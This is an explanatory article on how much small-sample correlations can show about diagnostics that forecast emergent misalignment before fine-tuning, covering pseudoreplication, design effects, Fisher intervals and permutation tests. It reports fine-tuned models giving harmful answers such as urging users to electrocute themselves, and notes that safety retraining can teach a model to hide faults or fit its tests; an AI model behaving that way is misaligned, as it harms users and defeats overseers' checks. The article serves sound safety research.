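# How much a correlation over a few points shows about an alignment diagnostic

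## What a pre-training diagnostic claims and how it is usually validated

A pre-training diagnostic is a score that developers compute before they train an AI model, in order to predict how the training will change its behaviour. Here "pre-training" means only "before the run in question", whereas in most writing on language models it means the first, very large round of training on text. The run in question is usually fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset, often a few thousand examples, to adapt it to a task or a style. People who propose such scores tend to compute them for a handful of datasets or prompts, train on each, and show that the score correlates with the later behaviour. The correlation often rests on four to ten points. How much it can show depends partly on the number of points and partly on what the diagnostic will be used for.

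### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Developers expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to change how a model does that task and little else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known exception. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves or calling for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The paper defines it as a rise in misaligned behaviour where both the prompts and the content of the behaviour fall outside the fine-tuning domain, and which reflects more than a loss of capability. A model that is fine-tuned on bad medical advice and then gives more of it does not meet this definition. Researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice in many fields, and even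 with data whose individual examples look innocent, such as statements of aesthetic preference.

The effect also does not appear reliably. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. A developer with a suspect dataset therefore cannot assume that it will misalign a model, and reading the data often does not show whether it will.

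Developers usually train a model first and audit it for misalignment afterwards. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, object that this is slow and expensive, and that the developer has to make the misaligned model before finding the fault. Repeated rounds of safety training to repair the model can also fit it to the tests that caught the problem, or teach it to hide the problem. A developer with a forecast could change the data instead. Chen and colleagues think forecasting matters most where AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments and no human would catch a bad model afterwards.

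The outcome to forecast is usually a rate. Investigators put a fixed set of questions to the trained model, and a second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The outcome is most commonly the share of coherent answers (those scoring above 50 for coherence) that score below 30 for alignment. This rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original study of emergent misalignment, the rate was 20% on eight questions that the investigators picked afterwards and 6% on the 48 they had registered in advance.

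### Three kinds of diagnostic

Most proposed diagnostics use the model's internal activations on the training data, its behaviour before the training run, or another language model's reading of the dataset.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They may carry statistical traces of the data that no human reader would notice. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over a dataset, adds that average to the activations of a model not yet trained on the dataset while it answers test questions, and takes its answers as the forecast. The paper reports that this takes about a fifth of the computing time that fine-tuning needs. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labeled. It breaks the activations into features,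 many of which have a readable meaning such as refusal or religious discussion, and forecasts that training will strengthen the features that are more active in the preferred answers. From one public dataset it predicted a change in how the model handles unsafe requests, and the model did score lower on safety after training. All such methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply them to proprietary models.

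It is simpler to observe how the model behaves before training. If it already misbehaves a little, or does so readily when a prompt invites it, training may strengthen the tendency. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) scores this behaviour to choose instructions that, when added to the training prompts, keep a model from learning an unwanted behaviour. The score cannot distinguish between prompts if the model refuses them all, because every prompt then scores near zero. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted trait before fine-tuning, possibly because the model was rejecting harmful requests.

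Chen and colleagues also used the untrained model's rate of misbehaviour alone to predict whether a given failure would emerge, and got an AUROC of 0.41. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged scores higher than a randomly chosen case where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

A language model can also read the dataset and judge it. When Chen and colleagues simply asked leading models for a probability, the models did poorly, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. They got better results by splitting the task into three steps. One model samples the dataset and writes a short report on its corrupting patterns. Another model uses the report to rate how coherently the data push towards each of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy. A small statistical model then combines the ratings with background rates to produce a probability. A dataset's highest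 rating among the 16 correlated at +0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged after fine-tuning.

Some scores that look like forecasts fall outside the definition. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Overlap Score, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model's weights in directions that its safety behaviour is sensitive to. The paper presents the score as a tool for prospective risk assessment that needs only the dataset and a precomputed map of the sensitive directions. But the formula takes the actual weight changes as input, so the score can be computed only after the fine-tuning run has finished. It might still let a developer skip the safety evaluation.

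### The usual validation

Suppose a team has five candidate datasets for fine-tuning a model and a diagnostic that gives every row of a dataset a number. The team averages the numbers within each dataset to get five group scores. It then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each dataset, asks all five trained models the same questions, and records each model's percentage of misaligned answers as the outcome. Each dataset's group score and outcome form one point on a plot, so the number of points, n, is five. If the points rise from left to right, the team reports a correlation and says that the diagnostic predicts misalignment.

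The correlation is usually Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here x is the group score, y is the outcome, and the bars mark their averages. A dataset adds to the numerator if its score and outcome are both above average or both below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. The denominator rescales the result to run from -1 (all points on a falling line) through 0 (no straight-line tendency) to 1 (all points on a rising line). r doesn't measure how steep the line is, so it can be just as high when the outcomes rise from 1% to 2% across the five datasets as when they rise from 1% to 90%.

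Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, with the team replacing each value by its place in the order, from first to fifth. It depends only on the order, so it can be high even if the points don't lie on a line, and one extreme value affects it less. With so few points, it changes in large steps. Five datasets in perfect order give 1, and swapping two neighbours in that order gives 0.9.

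Some authors report R² instead, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictor accounts for. For a straight-line fit with one predictor, it is the square of r, so an R² of 0.58 corresponds to an r of about 0.76.

Each outcome also depends on random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so changing it repeats the run with different ones. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on insecure and on secure code under two seeds. With one seed, the insecure version was 0.99 points worse on a ten-point alignment scale, which was not statistically significant. With the other, the gap was 2.06 points and clearly significant. A team that ran only one seed would have recorded a different outcome depending on which one it used. Careful teams therefore average several runs per point, at least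 five in most of the experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

The test of the Overlap Score follows this pattern, except that the score becomes available late. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, from everyday dialogue summaries to openly harmful examples, and had a judge rate the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 dangerous requests. When they trained all the weights, higher overlap generally went with more harm, except on one dataset. When they used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only small add-on matrices, they saw no clear relation. This is a serious restriction because LoRA is very common in this field.

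The points in such a correlation can be datasets, prompts or clusters of features. Wichers and colleagues used prompts and reported values of r between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. Bhalla and colleagues used clusters of features, plotting forecast against observed change, and found an R² of 0.9 for one version of their method and 0.58 for another. All of those clusters come from one training run on one dataset, so the result shows how well the method forecasts which features change in that run. It doesn't test whether the method could tell a harmful dataset from a harmless one.

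*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used evaluation questions as points, 320 in one set and 1,414 in another. The activations that a question produced before fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in how well-aligned the answers to it were afterwards. These activations help to predict which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly. They cannot predict which dataset will cause misalignment, because they are measured before the model is trained on any of the datasets. Zhang and colleagues also note that if the starting model alone determined the scores, a given question would score nearly the same whichever narrow dataset was used, which is not what they found.

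### Four claims of rising strength

People cite correlations like these in support of quite different claims. From weakest to strongest:

1. Some association exists between the score and the outcome.
2. The diagnostic ranks new datasets correctly, from least to most harmful.
3. It predicts the size of the effect.
4. It is safe to use for deciding whether to train.

Each needs more evidence than the one before. To show an association, the pattern in the points only has to be too strong to put down to chance. A score can meet that standard and still not help a developer pick the less harmful of two datasets. For example, one input to Chen and colleagues' forecaster is how often each failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs. On its own, this background rate reaches an AUROC of 0.713 across all cases, because some failures are more common than others. But the rate for a given failure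 mode is the same for every dataset, so within any single failure mode its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A claim about ranking applies to datasets that nobody has trained on yet, so the evidence has to come from a held-out test, using datasets or models that the team did not use to build or tune the diagnostic. Five points that the team consulted while choosing a formula do not qualify, even if the correlation is strong.

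A diagnostic can rank datasets correctly and still be entirely wrong about the size of their effects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on four datasets, each built to make the model favour one thing without appearing to mention that thing. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the favoured thing.

| Favoured thing | Before tuning | Forecast | After tuning | Forecast change | Actual change |
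|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | +12.6 | +89.0 |
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | +7.6 | +5.8 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | +7.2 | -72.4 |

Across the four points in the last two columns, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's r is 0.79. Yet the forecast for Reagan missed most of an enormous shift, and the forecast for New York City had the wrong sign. The perfect rank agreement is also fragile, because it depends on gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points between forecasts. Spearman's correlation drops to -0.4 if the forecast rates are compared with the final rates, instead of comparing the changes. To support a claim about the size of the changes, a team would have to show how far the forecasts missed, in percentage points, on held-out datasets.

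Deciding whether to train is easier than forecasting the size of an effect in one respect, because the developer only needs to predict whether the result will be acceptable. But the developer also needs to know how often a harmful dataset gets a reassuring score and how much harm such a miss would do, and those error rates have to hold for the next model and the next kind of data. Mistakes are most likely close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, where a validation with five points may have no datasets at all. Chen and colleagues' complete forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 on 426 held-out cases, each pairing a model and a dataset that were both new to it. That is far more evidence than the usual handful of points, but they still conclude that such forecasts cannot yet reliably guide the choice of training data.

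## Count the independent points

A validation often has fewer independent points than its plot shows. A point is independent if its error shares no source, such as a training run, dataset or model, with the errors of other points. Chen and colleagues, for instance, tested their forecaster on 426 cases, but these come from 27 fine-tuned models and nine datasets, six of which are variants of one corpus. Points that share a source of error tend to err in the same direction, so a plot with hundreds of them can hold little more information than a plot with five.

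Statisticians call the mistake of counting such points separately pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, illustrates it with a test of a wireless network. One run may log a million data packets, but all of them travel through the same layout of devices under the same seed, so an engineer who wants to know how the network performs in other layouts has only one observation. The guide recommends finding the level at which the experimenter draws new conditions and using that as the unit. Its safe default is to reduce each run to a single number and do all the statistics on those numbers.

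### Where the extra dots come from

Some plots use checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during a training run. Training continues from each checkpoint to the next, so neighbouring checkpoints are almost the same model and aren't independent points. Measuring an old checkpoint again doesn't add an independent point either. *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* (2026), a paper on model design, lists which of its results come from the same trained models and notes that new evaluations of a checkpoint do not create new independent runs.

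In other plots, the points are many test questions put to one trained model. If an unlucky seed made that model unusually harmful, its answers to most of the questions will be worse, so the points aren't independent. The same is true when the points are many traits of one model, such as the 265 values that *Where do LLM values come from* tracks in the open model Olmo.

Several models trained on the same dataset may not be independent points, even though each had its own training run. If the dataset has a harmful pattern that the diagnostic misses, the diagnostic will be wrong about all of them at once. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model or the type of failure did, so this is a serious worry in practice.

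### The claim decides the unit

Whether points count as independent depends on what the team wants to conclude. Questions are the right unit for showing that a diagnostic predicts which questions one particular model will answer badly, and the team may have hundreds of them. But to show that the diagnostic ranks new datasets, the team needs many datasets, no matter how many questions each model answers.

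Extra questions make each outcome more precise. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on one dataset of risky financial advice under 29 learning schedules (plans for how fast the model learns at each stage). Across runs of this kind, they correlated the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training data, with the alignment score of its answers. The correlation was 0.44 when they scored the models on 24 questions about harmful topics and 0.84 on the full set of 320, because the scores were less noisy with more questions. But every run used the same dataset, so the 0.84 correlation is no evidence that training loss would rank different datasets correctly.

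*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) has a design better suited to claims about datasets. It assembled 49 preference datasets, ten times as many as the usual validation uses, and trained a separate copy of each starting model on each one. Each dataset has 4,000 pairs of answers that favour one value, and no pair appears in two datasets. The datasets draw on the same public collections, so they are probably more alike than datasets from unrelated sources would be.

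### The design effect

Points in a cluster, such as all the questions put to one model, are seldom exact copies of each other. A standard formula estimates how many independent points they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

Here n is the total number of points and m is the number of points per cluster. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance between clusters. The denominator is called the design effect. If the ICC is 0, points in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and n_eff equals n. If it is 1, the points within each cluster are identical, and n_eff equals the number of clusters.

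The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose there are k clusters of m points, and the points have total variance σ². Averaging within a cluster divides the within-cluster part of the variance by m but leaves the between-cluster part as it was. Averaging over the clusters then divides both parts by k:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left(\text{ICC} + \frac{1 - \text{ICC}}{m}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}\bigr), \qquad n = km$$

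With n independent points the variance would be σ²/n, so clustering multiplies it by the design effect.

If the team with five datasets asks each of its five trained models twelve questions and plots every question separately, the plot has 60 dots in five clusters of twelve. With an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5, so the 60 dots are equivalent to about 9 independent ones. Doubling the number of questions raises the equivalent number only to 9.6, and no number of questions can raise it above 10, the number of clusters divided by the ICC. Doubling the number of datasets instead, with twelve questions each, raises it to about 18.

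The ICC can be much higher than 0.5. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) selected 114 checkpoints, disturbed their training in a fixed way, and repeated the disturbance to see how much the response varied. Differences between checkpoints made up 93% of the variance, even after the analysis removed differences between whole runs. At an ICC of 0.93, ten repeats on one checkpoint are worth 1.06 independent measurements.

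The answer of 9 in the example is larger than the number of datasets, which is five, because an average over twelve questions is less noisy than a single dot. But the diagnostic gives one score per dataset, so the dots form five columns, and the team has seen only five cases of how far a dataset can fall from the line. Any confidence interval for a claim about new datasets should therefore start from n = 5.

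The formula is also exact only for averages. For a correlation, it is a reasonable approximation when all the dots in a cluster have the same diagnostic score, as they do here. When the score differs from question to question, clustering usually removes less information, but then much of the evidence is about differences between questions rather than between models. The formula also accounts only for clustering by model. Every model answered the same twelve questions, so one badly worded question would affect all five clusters.

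### Questions as points

The correlations across questions in Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters. For each fine-tuned model, they correlated the average harmlessness of its answers to each question with the harmlessness of the base model's answers to the same questions. The base model had no instruction or safety training, but the version they fine-tuned came later and was already safe. In one case that they report in full, this later version scored at least 97 out of 100 on every question, which leaves almost no variation to correlate.

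| Questions | Fine-tuned models | Average r | Models with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 320 | 7 | 0.30 | 6 |
| 1,414 | 5 | 0.30 | 3 |

The last column counts the models whose correlation is significant at the 1% level. The average correlation is nearly the same in every row, so the counts differ mostly because of the number of questions. With 24 questions, r has to reach about 0.52 to be significant, but with 1,414 it only needs to reach about 0.07.

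The 24 questions are not independent, because they are eight questions each asked in three formats: plain, with a request to answer in JSON, and with a template to follow. In the case reported in full, the base model's scores for the plain and JSON versions of a question are always less than five points apart, while its scores for different questions range from 67 to 98. The JSON versions therefore add very little information about the base model.

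With 1,414 questions, each model's correlation is quite precise, and the correlations differ greatly between models. Two of the five models failed the test, so their correlations were within about 0.07 of zero. For the average to be 0.30, the other three must have averaged between about 0.45 and 0.55. Asking more questions would not reduce this spread, because the models themselves differ. The five models came from two starting models and three datasets, so an estimate of how strong the relation will be after training on a new dataset rests on three datasets.

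The result does support the modest claim that questions which drew harmful answers from the base model tended to draw them again after fine-tuning. At r = 0.3, though, the base model's score on a question accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Neither that score nor the question's activations before fine-tuning helps in choosing between datasets.

### Traits and stretches of training as points

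In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) report a correlation of 0.9993 over 70 points. They study reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training can also spread an unrewarded trait if it is common among the rewarded answers. In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems that came with a hint, and only correct answers earned a reward. When at least half of the hints in training were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

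They track such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega \, \Delta s]$$

T is the average level of the trait, s is the trait score of one answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The first term is positive if answers with more of the trait became more likely. The second term covers traits measured inside the model, where the same answer's score can change by Δs as the model changes.

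The 70 points come from an experiment on internal features. In each of three runs, Soubki and colleagues divided training into seven stretches between saved checkpoints and followed ten features that correlated with reward at the start. This gives 70 points per run, each comparing the change the equation gave with the change they measured directly.

These points are far from independent, because a single batch of 512 answers supplied the estimates for all ten features in each stretch. In the first stretch, the values of ω were so uneven that the batch was worth only about 12 answers in one run and 6 in each of the others. If those few answers were unusual, all ten points would be off together. The first stretch also contains the largest changes, and without it the average correlation falls to 0.897.

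Soubki and colleagues computed a correlation within each of the three runs and reported the mean and spread, rather than pooling all 210 dots. Reporting them this way is right for showing how much the result varies from run to run. The sample size is n = 3 for a claim about new runs with this setup, but n = 1 for a claim about other models or tasks, because all three runs trained the same model on the same arithmetic problems.

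Three runs may well be enough for Soubki and colleagues' purpose, because the Price equation is true by definition and the experiment mainly tests whether a few hundred sampled answers can estimate its terms well. But computing ω requires the updated model, so they describe the method as accounting rather than forecasting. The 0.9993 is therefore not evidence that a pre-training diagnostic works.

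### Checkpoints as points

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, had far more checkpoints, but they treated each run, rather than each checkpoint, as a replicate. They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, five times each, for 90 runs in total. During each run they measured how much the training examples differ in which of the model's weights they act on, and compared this with the gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and on held-out data. They computed one correlation per run, across its checkpoints. The correlations averaged 0.84 and were positive in all 90 runs.

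Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if they are unrelated. Li and colleagues therefore removed a time trend from both series and correlated what was left. The average correlation was 0.77 after removing a straight-line trend and between 0.44 and 0.47 after removing a curved one. Even with the curved trend removed, the correlation was positive in about 80 of the 90 runs. Removing the trend may also have removed some real association, but a good part of the original 0.84 could come from a shared trend over time. The 90 runs are also clustered, since they repeat 18 combinations of model and task. They cover only 6 tasks, so the sample size for a claim about new tasks is 6.

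An alternative to averaging within runs is to give each run its own baseline in the statistical model, called a random intercept. Marosi and Antal (2026) did this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They withheld the training signal for one skill, such as getting out of check in chess, and restored it at various checkpoints to see how much data the model then needed to learn the skill. They fitted their statistical model to 312 of these follow-up runs, which branched off from 27 source runs. With a baseline for each source run, the analysis doesn't count what a run's branches have in common as new evidence each time. This method keeps all 312 points and accounts for the clustering, but it needs a reasonable number of clusters. With only five, the baselines would be hard to estimate.

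### How to find n

A reader can usually work out n from a paper's description of its methods:

1. State the claim, including what it generalises over, such as new datasets.
2. List what the team sampled at each level and how many of each.
3. Take n from the level that the claim generalises over, and reduce everything below that level to one number per unit.
4. Check whether the units at that level have a common origin.

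For the plot with 60 dots, the list looks like this:

| Level | Number | Claim for which this is n |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 1 | The diagnostic works on other models |
| Datasets | 5 | It works on new datasets |
| Runs per dataset | 1 | A dataset's outcome would be similar if the team trained again |
| Questions | 12 | The outcomes would be similar with other questions |

A 1 in this table means the team has no evidence on that claim. With one run per dataset, the team also cannot tell a harmful dataset from an unlucky seed.

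The last step can require judgement. Two of the five datasets in Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the base model contain the same chemistry questions from a public forum, one with the highest-voted answers and the other with the lowest-voted. They count as separate datasets for a claim about the quality of answers, but for a claim about new subject areas they are closer to one, so n is nearer to four than to five.

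## Compute the uncertainty of a correlation from few points

After counting the independent points, a reader can work out how far the reported correlation might be from the true one, which is the value the team would get by training on an unlimited number of datasets of the same kind. With five datasets, the two values can be very far apart.

Suppose the team with five datasets gets these results. The numbers are invented, but typical of a validation that looks successful.

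| Dataset | Diagnostic score | Misaligned answers (%) | Score minus average | Rate minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 | -0.3 | -10.2 | 3.06 |
| B | 0.2 | 9 | -0.2 | -3.2 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | -6.2 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 20 | +0.1 | +7.8 | 0.78 |
| E | 0.8 | 24 | +0.4 | +11.8 | 4.72 |

The average score is 0.4 and the average rate is 12.2%. The products add up to 9.20, the squared deviations of the scores to 0.30, and those of the rates to 352.8. Pearson's r is therefore

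$$r = \frac{9.20}{\sqrt{0.30 \times 352.8}} = 0.894$$

The usual reading is that this correlation is very strong and that the diagnostic accounts for 80% of the variation in outcomes. Dataset E contributes more than half of the numerator.

### Fisher's interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over repeated studies, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. For many statistics, adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives such an interval. The textbook standard error of a correlation is (1 - r²)/√(n - 1), which is 0.10 in the example. That would put the true correlation between 0.70 and 1.09, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

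In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1925) warned against using this formula for small samples. His example was a correlation of -0.629 between autumn rainfall and the wheat harvest over 20 years. According to the formula, chance alone would produce such a correlation about 6 times in a million, but the correct figure was about 3,000.

The formula fails for two reasons. It needs the true correlation, and the observed r is a poor substitute when n is small. It also assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the true value. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) notes that the distribution of estimates is heavily skewed when the true correlation is close to 1 or -1. If the true correlation is 0.9, for example, an estimate can be at most 0.1 too high but can be much further off in the other direction.

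Fisher's remedy was to convert r to a scale without limits, find the interval there, and convert it back:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \operatorname{atanh}(r), \qquad \text{standard error of } z \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

This function works because it stretches the scale most where r varies least. If the true correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of r across samples is about (1 - ρ²)/√(n - 1). Near ρ, a small change in r changes z by 1/(1 - ρ²) times as much. Multiplying the two cancels 1 - ρ², so the standard error of z depends almost entirely on n. Using n - 3 instead of n - 1 makes the approximation more accurate in small samples.

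For the five datasets, the calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the correlation: z = atanh(0.894) = 1.443.
2. Find the standard error: 1/√2 = 0.707.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way: 1.443 ± 1.386, or 0.057 to 2.829.
4. Convert both ends back with the inverse function, tanh: 0.06 to 0.99.

The data are therefore compatible with either a nearly perfect diagnostic or a nearly useless one. If the true correlation were 0.06, the score would account for less than half a percent of the variation between datasets.

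The interval barely excludes zero. Fisher also pointed out that z is slightly too large on average, by about r/(2(n - 1)), but considered this bias unimportant for a single sample because it is small compared with the standard error. In the example the bias is 0.11, and subtracting it from z changes the interval to -0.05 to 0.99, so it matters little which side of zero the lower end falls on.

### What the interval assumes

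The points have to be independent, so counting the independent points comes before computing the interval. If the team had plotted its 60 question-level dots and used n = 60, the same r of 0.894 would have given an interval of 0.83 to 0.94.

The formula also assumes that scores and outcomes together follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (Kazemi and Jafari, 2014) tested the formula on simulated data. With normal data, Fisher's interval covered the true value close to 95% of the time, even at n = 5. With data that had more extreme values than a normal distribution, coverage was still about 93% at n = 5 but only 87% at n = 25, because the interval narrows with more data even when the assumption behind it is false. None of the 17 methods was satisfactory for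 strongly skewed data. Misalignment rates are often skewed, since they can't go below zero and many datasets produce almost no misalignment while a few produce a lot. Five points are too few to check for skew.

The third assumption is that the team sampled its datasets at random rather than picking them for their scores. Fisher gave the example of a study of height in fathers and daughters. He wrote that if an experimenter chose only fathers of 63 and 72 inches, the correlation coefficient would be "almost meaningless", although the experiment could still show how much taller the daughters of tall fathers are. Teams that validate diagnostics often do something similar by choosing datasets that range from plainly harmless to openly harmful. A wide range of scores raises r even if the diagnostic is no more accurate. In the example, if the slope of the line and the scatter around it stayed the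 same but the scores were spread half as widely, r would be about 0.71 instead of 0.89. A developer choosing between several similar datasets is working with this narrower spread.

With n = 3, the standard error is 1/√0, so the interval runs from -1 to 1. Kazemi and Jafari therefore list the method as not applicable. Three points can still give a p-value, but r would have to reach 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level.

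### The table by number of points

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one, in either direction, if the true correlation is zero. A result is significant at the 5% level if p is below 0.05. Fisher's book gives a test for this that is exact for normal data:

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The p-value comes from comparing t with the t distribution with n - 2 degrees of freedom. In the example, t is 3.46 and p is 0.041. This test is equivalent to testing whether the fitted line has a nonzero slope, so unlike the interval, it remains valid when a team chooses its datasets based on their scores.

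Solving the formula for r gives the smallest correlation that is significant at each n. The other columns give Fisher's 95% interval around two strong observed correlations.

| n | Smallest significant r | Interval if r = 0.8 | Interval if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | -0.70 to 1.00 | -0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 | -0.28 to 0.99 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.81 | -0.03 to 0.98 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
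| 8 | 0.71 | 0.22 to 0.96 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.94 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

At n = 4 or 5, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with no relation or even a negative one. At n = 10, the same correlation comfortably rules out zero, but the diagnostic could still be anything from weak to excellent. The upper ends of the intervals barely change down the table, so extra datasets mainly help a team rule out weak correlations.

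The second column also implies that significant results from small samples are exaggerated. With five datasets, no positive correlation below 0.88 is significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive result will overstate it by at least 0.37. Papers that report only significant correlations over five points will therefore report only very high ones, regardless of how good the diagnostics are.

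*At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) examines how a correlation changes as participants are added. In one online survey, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274, and it stayed within 0.1 of its final value only from the 161st participant on. In simulations with the modest correlations typical of psychology, 80% of runs stayed within about 0.1 of the true correlation once the sample reached about 250. People often quote this figure as a general rule.

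The figure depends heavily on the true correlation. For a true correlation of 0.7, the required sample was only 65. Dean Eckles and André Kretzschmar later reported that the code mistakenly defined the tolerated range on the scale of r, when the authors had meant to use z. The authors' correction in their public code repository, nicebread's *corEvol*, gives about 260 on the z scale for every true correlation. But they argue there that the r scale is the better choice, and a rerun on that scale reproduced the original table almost exactly. Since a useful diagnostic should correlate strongly with outcomes, 65 is the more relevant number, and even that is more datasets than most teams could afford to train on. The simulations started at n = 20, so they don't cover a sample of five.

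### The exact permutation test

A team that doubts the assumption of normality can use a permutation test. If the diagnostic is unrelated to the outcomes, each of the five rates was equally likely to be paired with any of the five scores. There are 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match them. The team computes the correlation for each, and the p-value is the share of these correlations that are at least as strong as the observed one. Odiase and Ogbonmwan's *Correlation Analysis* explains that such a test does not refer to any population distribution. It still requires independent points, because otherwise the 120 matchings would not be equally likely.

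In the example, three matchings give a Pearson correlation of 0.894 or higher: the real one, the one with both columns in perfect order, and one other. Another three give -0.894 or lower. The two-sided p-value is therefore 6/120, or exactly 0.05. The t-test gives 0.041, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold only because the test assumes normality.

Spearman's correlation is 0.9, because datasets B and C are in the wrong order. Of the 120 possible orderings, five give a correlation of at least 0.9: the perfect one and the four that swap a single pair of neighbours. Five more give −0.9 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, a teaching page, finds the same correlation in a sample of the same size significant in a one-sided test, which counts only the positive direction, but not in a two-sided one.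 A team can fairly use the one-sided test if it chose it beforehand and would have treated a strong negative correlation as a failure.

The number of orderings also limits how small the p-value can get. Four datasets have only 24 orderings, so even a perfect ranking has a two-sided p of 2/24, or 0.083, and no result can be significant at the 5% level in this test. With five datasets, the minimum is 2/120, or 0.017, and only a perfect ranking is significant. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives thresholds of 0.886 for six points, 0.738 for eight and 0.648 for ten.

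In the example, a team could report a p-value of 0.041, 0.05 or 0.083. All three calculations are correct, but they differ in how much they assume and what they measure. The evidence is about equally weak in each case. A careful team would choose one test before seeing the outcomes, so that it isn't tempted to report the lowest p-value.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A simple check is to remove each dataset in turn and recompute r from the other four.

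| Dataset removed | r from the other four |
|---|---|
| A | 0.83 |
| B | 0.91 |
| C | 0.96 |
| D | 0.92 |
| E | 0.78 |

Dataset E matters most, as its share of the numerator suggested. Without it, r falls to 0.78 and Fisher's interval runs from -0.72 to nearly 1. But r stays well above zero in every row, so no single dataset accounts for the whole pattern.

A single extreme dataset can produce a high correlation. Suppose four mild datasets have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 and misalignment rates of 2, 6, 2 and 6%, so that r is exactly 0. Adding one openly harmful dataset, with a score of 0.8 and a rate of 24%, raises r to 0.96. That is higher than in the running example, and the p-value is lower too. But the diagnostic has only distinguished one extreme dataset from four mild ones, which a person could probably do by reading a few rows. A scatter plot would show this at once, and a paper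 that reports a correlation over so few points should always include one.

This check finds influential points, but its range of results, 0.78 to 0.96 in the running example, is not a confidence interval. Any two of the five subsets share three of their four datasets, so the results vary far less than results from new datasets would.

### Why the bootstrap misleads with five points

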